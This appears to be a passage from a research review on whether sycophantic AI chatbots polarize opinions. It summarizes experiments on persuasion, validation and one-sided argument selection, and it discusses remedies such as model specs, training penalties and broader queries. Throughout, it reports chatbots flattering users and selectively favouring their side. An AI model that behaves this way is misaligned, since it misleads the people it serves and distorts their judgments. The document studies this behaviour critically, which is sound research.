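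The most persuasive strategy, concentrating on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two psychological techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Deep canvassing is probably the closest of these strategies to validation, although a canvasser listens in order to change someone's mind.

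Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had trained themselves. These percentages measure how well the number of claims explains why some chatbots persuaded more than others, not how much of the average effect came from facts. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved people by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points each, the claims would account for only about 1.7 of those points, if the relationship is linear down to zero claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also randomized the strategies, not the number of claims, so some of the apparent effect of claims may be due to something that accompanied them, such as a more confident manner.

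Hause Lin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues tested the effect of facts more directly. Their chatbots talked to voters in the United States, Canada and Poland about candidates in national elections. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when they could not use facts and evidence. The remaining effect could have come from moral arguments, the chatbot's stated position or its manner.

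False claims do not seem to have been necessary for persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. After they accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones added to persuasion. A chatbot that selects true facts may therefore be about as persuasive as one that makes false claims.

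Neither team set out to compare facts with validation, and their chatbots often argued against the participant, which is the opposite of sycophancy. The same facts may move opinions less when they support what someone already thinks. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points overall, but by 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the assigned position. If those participants made up half of the sample, everyone else moved by only about 3.6 points. That is much closer to the small rise in extremity that Rathje and colleagues found with their sycophantic chatbot.

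### When the opinion is about oneself

The best evidence that validation matters comes from studies of personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and five colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants imagined being a person whom online forum users had judged to be at fault in a dilemma, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what that person had done. Others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. All of them then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference a sycophantic reply made to each rating.

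| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Even the smallest effect on feeling right is about 17% of the length of the scale, far larger than any effect Rathje and colleagues found on political attitudes. The replies also seem to have influenced what participants wrote to the other person. Among those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

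Both ratings depended on whether the reply approved of the user's behaviour. A friendly manner does not explain these results, because warm, human-like replies had much the same effect as neutral, machine-like ones. Labelling replies as human or as AI also made little difference.

But Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies were also significantly less likely to mention or consider the other person's perspective, which in a quarrel is the main argument against one's own side. Suppose a woman asks whether she was wrong to leave a friend's wedding early. One reply tells her that she had every right to look after herself, and another tells her that she was wrong because her friend had been counting on her to give a speech. If she feels more in the right after the first reply, the cause could be its approval or its failure to mention the speech.

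Two more replies would separate these explanations, one that approves of her leaving but mentions the speech and one that disapproves without mentioning it. If the approving reply made her feel just as right whether or not it mentioned the speech, the effect would come from validation. Cheng and colleagues' exploratory analysis of the other person's perspective shows that the replies differed in content, but not how much that difference mattered.

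The choice of comparison group may matter even more. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and had no neutral group because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, but they were more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them.

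These results suggest that much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from disapproval making people less sure of themselves. They don't rule out an effect of approval, because people who read neutral replies as approval would have received some validation too. Blaming someone else is also a different outcome from feeling in the right.

Validation may influence people more in personal conflicts than in politics because it is more relevant to the question at issue. An outsider's verdict that "you did nothing wrong" is some evidence about whether a person behaved badly, whereas "you've thought about this carefully" has no bearing on whether a driving charge cuts traffic. Premise 4 could therefore be right about public issues but wrong about people's judgments of their own behaviour.

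### How evidence and validation could work together

An assistant that lists four reasons for the charge and one against seems to favour the charge, even if it never says so. People might therefore be responding to the agreement they infer from the list and not to the facts in it. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment gives some reason to doubt this. The sycophantic chatbots without facts agreed with people openly, but this had no detectable effect on extremity compared with open disagreement. Implied agreement is unlikely to have a larger effect than open agreement, unless people give it extra weight because the assistant has shown that it knows the subject.

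Researchers could test this by having an assistant say that it picked its arguments at random, which would remove the hint about its position. Persuasive arguments theory predicts that the arguments would still change people's opinions, whereas the effect would mostly disappear if people were mainly responding to implied agreement.

A list of reasons can also suggest that most people share the user's view. Neither the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues nor the experiment on ranked-choice voting varied what participants heard about public opinion. The evidence for the part of premise 4 about perceived consensus therefore comes mainly from the older experiments with groups.

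Validation might also work by making people trust the facts more. In the two experiments by Cheng and colleagues where participants knew they were dealing with an AI, those who read sycophantic replies trusted its competence 6–8% more and its integrity 6–9% more. Sycophancy also had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective. If arguments gained weight in proportion to trust, a 9% increase in trust would raise a 2.68-point effect to only about 2.92 points.

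The link between trust and persuasion is uncertain. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, people who believed machines are generally more accurate or objective than humans were more influenced by slanted information, but people who already trusted AI were less influenced. Perhaps they had used AI enough to know its faults, or perhaps general trust in AI differs from trust in a particular answer. An experiment that measured trust in each answer could distinguish between these explanations.

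The other indirect route is that people who enjoy validation may return to a one-sided assistant more often and hear more of its arguments. Participants in two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated themselves 13% more likely to consult the sycophantic AI again. Even if that meant 13% more visits, each with the same effect, the total effect on opinion would rise by only 13%.

Validation could matter more when people choose between assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one was the choice of 54.6%. These people were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra sycophancy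 less enjoyable and did not choose the advice that polarized them more. They were making decisions about matters such as money, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were discussing their personal lives, where feeling understood may be much of what people want.

If people choose assistants for validation, then praise helps determine which assistant's arguments they hear. A one-sided assistant that stopped praising its users would lose some of them, and the rest would still hear only one side. If it instead kept the praise and balanced its arguments, all of its users would hear both sides, and most of them might stay.

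Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study offers some evidence on repeated use. Participants talked to their assigned chatbot every other day. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but their certainty stayed level or fell slightly. They discussed personal topics, and the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so the results may not apply well to someone who returns to the same political question with an assistant that has a record of which side they are on.

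## Whether using an assistant pushes people further apart

Premise 5 is that people end up further apart after using an assistant than they would have been without one. It doesn't follow from the other four. An assistant can favour each user's side, and users can fail to allow for this, but they can still learn about drawbacks they had overlooked from the same conversations. Testing the premise requires a comparison group that uses no assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann included one and found that ordinary chatbot advice brought people's choices closer together.

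### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions drawn at random from a set of thirty. Other economists had assembled the set, which kept the researchers from picking questions likely to produce a particular result. The decisions included how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and how many dull counting jobs to take on for pay. Most of the decisions could affect how much participants were paid.

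Before each decision, participants said which of two options they were leaning toward. About a third of the time, they then decided without using a chatbot. Otherwise, they first chatted for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each chat began with a prewritten message stating the participant's leaning, and participants edited only 14% of these messages. Half of the chats used the baseline chatbot, and half used the more sycophantic version, which was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Every participant made three or four decisions under each condition, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the results.

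Without a chat, the average choices of those who leaned up and those who leaned down were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The table gives changes in choices and divergence in the same units.

| Change compared with no chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting share of the chatbot's arguments | 62% | 77% |
| Choices of those who leaned up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Choices of those who leaned down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
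| Divergence | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| 95% interval for divergence | −0.285 to −0.147 | −0.104 to +0.038 |

The baseline chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap between the two camps, which moved toward each other by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap barely narrowed, but choices were not measurably further apart than they were without a chat. The interval is consistent with the gap widening by at most about 0.04 standard deviations.

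The estimate was negative, indicating narrowing, for 25 of the 30 decisions. Only the decision about how much to pay for two bags of coffee came close to a statistically significant widening, and one such result is unsurprising among thirty tests.

Three decisions exaggerated the narrowing, however, because they offered only two options. Someone who would already have picked one option cannot become more extreme, so any change of mind narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty about which option was right instead of these three choices, the overall narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is still clearly different from zero.

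The more sycophantic chatbot did drive people apart in how confident they were. After most decisions, participants rated how sure they were that the right answer lay above some threshold, such as sending more than half of the $3. The gap between the two camps on this measure was 0.12 standard deviations wider after the more sycophantic chats than with no chat. The baseline chatbot did not widen it. People who had talked to the more sycophantic chatbot chose much as they would have alone, but were surer that they were on the right side. That could make them harder to persuade later, but the experiment did not test this.

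These results surprised most experts. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices apart, in effect inferring premise 5 from premise 2. Only 10% expected the gap between choices to narrow by at least as much as it did.

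More sycophancy meant less narrowing, but even among the experts who predicted a narrowing, nearly three-quarters expected the opposite, perhaps because they thought people would see through the flattery and think again. Only six of the 249 experts predicted both that a sycophantic chatbot would bring choices together and that its sycophancy would reduce this effect.

### Which part of the conversation mattered

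To separate the effects of one-sidedness, agreement and flattery, Conlon and Schwardmann compared individual conversations. Supporting share, their measure of one-sidedness, best predicted how far apart the two camps' choices were afterwards, followed by agreement and then flattery. In a regression that included all three, the coefficients were 0.30 for supporting share, 0.13 for agreement and 0.04 for flattery, apparently on a common scale.

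This finding is correlational, because nobody assigned the supporting share at random. A participant determined to save may steer the chatbot towards reasons to save, then save a great deal, as she would have done anyway.

The chatbot's first replies to the standard opening messages avoid this problem. Decisions with more one-sided first replies also showed less narrowing. But the decisions differed in other ways that could explain this. Where there was little to learn about a decision, the chatbot may have had few points to raise against the user's leaning, and the lack of new information would then account for both the one-sided replies and the smaller narrowing.

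Flattery may also have a larger effect than its coefficient shows. Research assistants rated it less consistently than they rated agreement, and errors in measuring a cause usually make its effect look smaller.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap mostly by telling people things they had missed, especially about the case against their leaning. On the seven decisions with a correct answer, participants' errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after a baseline chat. The gap also seemed to narrow more when participants had at first misunderstood the decision (0.36 versus 0.19), although that difference could be due to chance.

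Extra time to think is an unlikely explanation, because the more sycophantic chats lasted just as long and barely changed people's choices. The chatbot also could not have merely added random noise, because noise would not have made the choices more accurate.

A third possibility is that participants discounted the supporting arguments because they knew that chatbots take the user's side. That would count against premise 3. If this were the main explanation, people who worry about sycophancy should have moved inwards more than others. But the narrowing was almost the same in both groups, at 0.22 among participants who listed sycophancy as a drawback of AI and 0.21 among the rest.

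### When one-sided advice polarizes

An answer that favours the user's side can still be less one-sided than the arguments the user already has in mind. Suppose a supporter of the driving charge knows eight arguments for it and two against, or 80% in favour. An assistant then gives her ten equally persuasive arguments. On average, she would get 6.2 for and 3.8 against if the supporting share is 62%, or 7.7 for and 2.3 against if it is 77%.

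| How she forms her opinion | Before | After, at 62% | After, at 77% | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all ten arguments new | 80% | 71% | 78.5% | 80% |
| Sum, all ten arguments new | +6 | +8.4 | +11.4 | 50% |
| Sum, half of the supporting arguments already known | +6 | +5.3 | +7.55 | 67% |

If her opinion follows the average, both answers make her more moderate. If it follows the sum and every argument is new to her, both make her more extreme. If she already knows half of the supporting arguments and none of the opposing ones, the sum falls with the 62% answer and rises with the 77% answer.

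The break-even formula for the adding rule extends to all of these cases. Let a be the share of her present arguments that support her side, and let k_s and k_o be the proportions of the assistant's supporting and opposing arguments that she already knows. She becomes more extreme if the answer's supporting share is above

a(1 − k_o) / [a(1 − k_o) + (1 − a)(1 − k_s)].

Under the adding rule, the threshold is one-half instead of a, whatever she already knows. Someone who averages becomes more extreme only if the arguments that are new to her are more one-sided than those she already has, while someone who adds becomes more extreme whenever most of the new arguments favour her side. If supporters and opponents are mirror images of each other, the same threshold separates answers that narrow the gap between them from answers that widen it.

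The first row of the table closely resembles the experiment. Her support falls by 9 points at a supporting share of 62% and by 1.5 points at 77%, a ratio of six to one. The two chatbots narrowed the gap by 0.216 and 0.033, a ratio of about six and a half to one. But the figures of eight and two are invented, and the adding rule fits just as well if she already knows three-quarters of the supporting arguments, because her score then falls by 2.25 and 0.375, which is also six to one. A straight line through the two measured effects reaches zero at a supporting share of about 80%, with a margin of error from roughly 75% to 90%. The experiment therefore roughly locates the break-even point for these decisions, but it doesn't show how people combine arguments.

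The calculation also assumes that she takes opposing arguments as seriously as supporting ones. If she gave them only half as much weight, the answer at 62% in the bottom row would add 3.1 points and subtract 1.9, making her more extreme. The same assistant, with the same balance of answers, could therefore bring people together on how much to save and push them apart on abortion.

### From savings accounts to politics

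Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to people's identity, but few of the decisions they studied were of that kind. Participants rated how strongly they supported a public policy in only one of them. That policy was a hypothetical measure, not associated with any party, that would raise every household's income by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation.

The closest they came to political disagreement was a group of decisions that involved morality, such as how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. For this group, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations, about half the average for all thirty decisions on the same measure. The estimate is too uncertain to tell whether the chatbot narrowed the gap less on these decisions than on the others (0.16), or whether it narrowed the gap at all.

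Political experiments have so far found that ordinary assistants do little to push people apart or bring them together. In Rathje and colleagues' study, unprompted GPT-4o did not significantly affect how extreme people's views were. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared policy discussions of about ten minutes with one of six models to deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public studies balanced briefing material and discusses it in moderated groups. The polls brought supporters of different parties closer together, but there was no evidence that the chats did. The six models had very similar effects on people's beliefs, although participants found DeepSeek-V3 accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. How much people like a model therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how much it changes their beliefs.

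Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with search engines in the largest study of political information-seeking, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They estimate from a survey that as many as 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 election. In their experiment, 1,147 people researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost exactly the same amount. Both also moved towards progressive views and away from conservative ones, by similar amounts.

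In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed. This had no detectable effect on people's beliefs compared with ordinary GPT-4o. Sycophancy could still have pushed people apart, because the analysis looked at average belief in true and false statements, and an average can stay the same while opinions diverge. Suppose half of the participants rate their agreement with a false claim at 5 out of 7 and the other half at 3. If a sycophantic chatbot moves them to 6 and 2, the gap between them doubles but the average stays at 4.

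The study's measure of "extremism" would miss this too, because it counts only people who cross the middle of the scale, and nobody in the example does. A person who went from mild to total agreement would count as unchanged. The study is good evidence that chatbots inform people about as well as search engines do, but it hardly tests premise 5. Its comparison group was also free to search for pages that suited their views, so a chatbot could have the same effect as a search engine and still leave people further apart than if they had looked nothing up.

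### Do chatbots pull people towards the centre?

A more optimistic argument is that assistants moderate political views because their own answers are near the political centre. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* journalist Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society to test how the most popular chatbots shape political conversations (*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*). All the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions. According to the news site Hvylya, Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left.

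A response in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. A chatbot can steer a conversation toward a position without necessarily moving its user's opinion there, and the survey responses came from a dataset that Burn-Murdoch had already used to study social media.

If the finding is right, its effect on divergence again depends on who uses which assistant. On a scale from −5 to +5, for example, a moderate assistant at −1 might move every user a tenth of the way towards its own position. People at −4 and +4 would move to −3.7 and +3.5, so the gap between them would shrink from 8 to 7.2. If people on the left used this assistant and people on the right used one at +1, strong partisans at −4 and +4 would still move closer together, to −3.7 and +3.7. But people with weak opinions, at −0.5 and +0.5, would move further apart, to −0.55 and +0.55.

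Chatbots designed to reduce polarization can do so. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested such chatbots on representative samples of 811 and 838 Americans, and the effects were still present a month later. The chatbots performed about as well overall as a fixed text, which suggests that much of the effect came from what they told people rather than from the conversation. Ordinary assistants are not designed for this purpose, so these results do not show what happens when someone asks ChatGPT about immigration.

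Chatbots can also improve how people feel about the other side without changing their views on an issue. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans discussed an issue they had picked with a chatbot that was presented as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. Conversations that defied expectations, such as when a chatbot from the other party agreed with the participant, reduced hostility between the parties and made people see the parties as less divided, but participants' own views on the issue hardly changed.

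### Evidence from ordinary use

In all of these experiments, people had a short, prearranged conversation. In real life, people choose their own questions, and the assistant may already have a lot of information about them.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a test that a Princeton University team ran on real accounts just before the US midterm elections in November 2026. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 ChatGPT users let a browser extension put political questions to their accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the partisan slant of each answer from −3 to +3 without knowing whether memory was on. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under a tenth of a point on that scale. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since sources and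 tone were much the same. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

These preliminary results support premise 2 under realistic conditions, because nobody told ChatGPT the users' politics for the study. They also suggest that the tilt is slight. A slant rating can't be converted into a supporting share, but a shift of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale looks far smaller than the difference between the two chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The Princeton team did not measure what users thought after reading the answers.

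The main field evidence that using an assistant pushes people further apart comes from Reddit. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from the site's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier, which removes any pattern that recurs every winter. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by checking whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

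After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 points further left and comments by conservative-leaning authors moved 0.003 points further right. The change is tiny compared with the length of the scale, but most comments score close to zero, and Wang and colleagues calculate that it would be enough to move the median comment on either side into that side's most extreme 30%. Average hostility fell by 0.004 from a typical level of about 0.50, and toxicity by 0.002 from about 0.17. Both also fell among comments that the researchers classified as written by humans, perhaps because people adapted to a more polite forum.

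Wang and colleagues attribute the ideological shift to sycophancy in replies. Comments that looked AI-assisted moved from the commenter's usual position towards that of the post they answered. This made replies to the other side more moderate and replies to the commenter's own side more extreme, and the second effect was stronger. The shift was about four times as large among less active commenters, whose comments became longer and more predictable after ChatGPT's launch, as one would expect if they had started using it.

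The weak point is how the researchers identified AI-assisted comments. They classified the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted, which fixed the size of that group in advance, whatever the true figure. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. It may therefore be picking out a style, such as long and formal comments, and people who write in that style may have always echoed the posts they answer. The overall shift after ChatGPT's launch doesn't depend on the detector. That shift could still reflect political events that winter, but Wang and colleagues found no similar shift when they moved the assumed launch date three weeks, six months or a year earlier.

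They also distinguish comments from beliefs. If a liberal asks ChatGPT to draft a reply to a liberal post and pastes in the result, the forum becomes more polarized even if her opinion doesn't change. But her readers may be affected, because they see one more argument for their side, possibly without ever having used an assistant. Experiments that compare users with non-users would miss this effect, because the non-users are exposed as well.

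Nobody yet knows how months of regular use affect opinions. Luettgau and colleagues described field data linking chatbot use to attitudes as "extremely sparse" in 2025. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month field experiment, argues that neither moderation nor mirroring has been adequately tested over the long term. The closest substitute is to compare frequent users with other people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among participants who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. That is mildly reassuring, but frequent users may differ from others in many ways, and no participant revisited a question during the experiment.

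With repeated use, the two rules for combining arguments lead to very different outcomes. Suppose an assistant keeps giving supporters and opponents of the driving charge new arguments, 62% of which support the user's own side. If people average, the supporters' stock of arguments approaches 62% in favour, wherever it began, so a supporter at 80% becomes more moderate and one at 55% becomes more extreme. The opponents' stock approaches 38% in favour in the same way. If people add, every ten new arguments push each camp another 2.4 points outwards until the new arguments run out. The two rules can produce similar results after one short conversation, as they did in the experiment, but they should produce different results after fifty conversations on the same question.

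## Ways to constrain evidence selection

Whether people add arguments up or average them, hearing more of the other side's case should leave them less extreme than they would otherwise be. Developers can therefore try to close the selection gap before anyone settles how opinions form. They can write rules for their models, train or prompt them differently, or change what the models retrieve from the web. Users can also try to adjust for the arguments they aren't shown.

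### Written rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The February 2025 version prohibited models from steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting key perspectives, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI released the current version on 29 October 2026, introducing it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models should still be objective by default, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but a model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like.

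The rule against guessing nearly bans user-dependent selection. A ban on hidden agendas would not be enough, because an assistant can give all users their own side of the argument without having an agenda of its own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may adjust its tone and style in response to hints, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity. A user who writes "I'm leaning towards supporting the charge" is giving a hint, not asking for a one-sided case, so the supporter and the opponent should get the same arguments.

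Memory makes the rule harder to apply. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several pages the October update added on how models should use context and a user's history. Models should adapt to what they know about a user without overgeneralizing from it. If a user once mentioned volunteering for a green party, that might be relevant to a question about joining a campaign, but it should not affect the evidence the model presents on whether a driving charge works. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

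Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats selective emphasis as a possible form of deception. Claude should not create false impressions, even with technically true statements. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, but not pretend that the evidence is balanced when it isn't. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character. A broad principle of honesty covers situations that no rule anticipates, but compliance is harder to check, because whether an answer leaves a false impression depends partly on what the reader already knew.

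OpenAI checks its models against the Spec with 596 test prompts that cover 225 parts of the document, an average of fewer than three per part (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in the test, 87%. Guo and Wolfe call this a "low-resolution view". The grader scores each reply separately, so this test, like OpenAI's test of political bias, could miss a slight tilt towards the user.

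Outsiders can run such tests too. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a test of 16 models against their developers' own rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models were relatively good at presenting varied political opinions, but a model that can describe many views on request may still steer people who haven't asked for them. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report how they get models to follow their specifications and how well the models do so. It would be useful for these reports to include the selection gap.

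Writing a rule also doesn't ensure that a trained model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec, and says it treats this as a serious bug. For example, training on human approval could teach a model to present evidence selectively even though the rules forbid it.

### Neutrality rules for US government purchases

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, includes accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars vendors from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report from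 December 2025 that the government would require vendors to measure political bias in the models they sell to it. Guidance from the White House budget office that month gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

These requirements mainly address fixed leans. A vendor that averaged a model's answers to neutral questions would miss any tailoring to the user. The order is also about judgements that developers build in intentionally, but selective presentation may be an accidental result of training on human approval. If an assistant favours the driving charge only when the user does, its vendor could argue that the user prompted the judgement. The order applies to government purchases, so it affects the assistants the public uses only if companies choose to use the same model for both.

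### Training models to give both sides the same evidence

A developer could train a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's leaning, and penalize it for mentioning different arguments to the two users. Let q be the quality of the answers, N the number of arguments in the pool, and sᵢ and oᵢ the proportions of answers to supporters and to opponents that mention argument i. The model's reward would be

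reward = q − λ × (1/N) × Σ |sᵢ − oᵢ|, summed over all the arguments,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the two residents' answers about the driving charge, six of the eight arguments appear in one answer but not the other, so the penalty is 0.75λ. The formula compares arguments one by one, so a model could not avoid the penalty by giving each user strong reasons for their own side and an equal number of weak ones against it.

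The model could avoid the penalty by giving everyone the same one-sided answer, or by mentioning no arguments at all, so the quality score has to reward answers that are complete and in proportion to the evidence. The developer also has to average over many answers before comparing the two groups. Suppose the model mentions a given argument in a third of its answers, whatever the user's leaning. By chance, that argument will appear in only one of the two answers in a pair 44% of the time. A penalty on single pairs would therefore teach the model to give the same few arguments every time.

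In 2025, a Google DeepMind team tested a simpler version of this idea. They trained models to respond the same way whether or not a prompt included a cue such as the user's suggested answer, and found that this reduced sycophancy. Another approach is to train on examples in which users are right about as often as they are wrong, so that their opinions don't help predict the right answer. Google researchers reported in 2023 that a small amount of this training made models less likely to echo users' opinions.

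Both teams measured whether models gave in to the user's answer, so their results don't show whether the models' choice of arguments changed. Training on right answers also cannot cover questions that have none, such as whether the driving charge is fair. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* warns that training a model to ignore users' opinions may also teach it to ignore the facts they supply.

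### Narrow questions and broader answers

A one-sided question can produce a one-sided answer. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this problem with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and future crime rates, and wrote search terms to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms were one-sided. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

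In a study of 713 people who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, people's beliefs about those effects had a 0.34 correlation with the slant of their search terms. Only 8% said they had chosen their search term to confirm what they believed, so most people seem to have slanted their searches without meaning to.

To find out whether the slant matters, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". After a Google search, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. The search results appear to have caused this, because beliefs did not differ in a follow-up where everyone unknowingly saw the same balanced results whatever their assigned term. The effect extended to behaviour. In a study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of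 those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

Chatbots had a similar effect. After 774 people read ChatGPT's answers to one-sided queries, those assigned opposite queries differed by about half a standard deviation in their views on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, even though the answers explicitly acknowledged the other side. A brief caveat at the end of an answer may therefore do little to balance it.

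People who already worry about caffeine are more likely to search for "caffeine health risks", so people on opposite sides see different evidence even when a search engine returns the same results for a given query to everyone, whatever their views. Leung and Urminsky tried to fix this by changing what the tool returned.

| What people used | Ordinary version | Broader version | Average belief afterwards |
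|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, caffeine (193 people) | Results for the person's own search term | The same, alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" | 4.22 and 4.72 |
| Search engine, ageing and thinking (770 people) | Results for the person's own search term | Results from both positive and negative perspectives | 3.28 and 3.88 |
| Chatbot, ageing and mental abilities (793 people) | The most relevant and accurate answer | A balanced answer with pros and cons | 3.40 and 3.98 |

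Higher numbers indicate more positive beliefs about caffeine or about how mental abilities change with age. The broader versions changed beliefs in all three studies, and people did not rate them as significantly less useful or relevant. The chatbot result is the most encouraging for developers, because the only change was an instruction in the prompt.

Leung and Urminsky describe these results as increased belief updating, but the studies in the table compared average beliefs, so they don't show that optimists and pessimists ended up closer together. A study of 751 people provides more direct evidence on divergence. Some searched for information about caffeine in their own words, while others had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". On average, two people who began four points apart ended about 2.6 points apart after using their own search terms and 2.2 points apart after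 using the broad one. Some narrowing would happen in both groups anyway because people's ratings fluctuate, but the broad search added a little more.

Most of the topics also involved little at stake for people. Leung and Urminsky expect broader results to help less when people hold strong views they are reluctant to change. They warn that where false claims are common, broader results expose some people to misinformation they would not otherwise have seen.

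### Turning statements into questions

An assistant can also broaden a query before answering it. Leung and Urminsky found that an AI-assisted version of Bing sometimes did this, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". However, one-sided queries about caffeine still shifted users' beliefs.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested a similar remedy for sycophancy. They reported in 2026 that models are more sycophantic when users make statements than when users ask questions, especially if the statements sound certain. Telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. This fits Kim and Khashabi's finding that models judge an argument more critically when they compare two positions than when a user presents one of them as a rebuttal.

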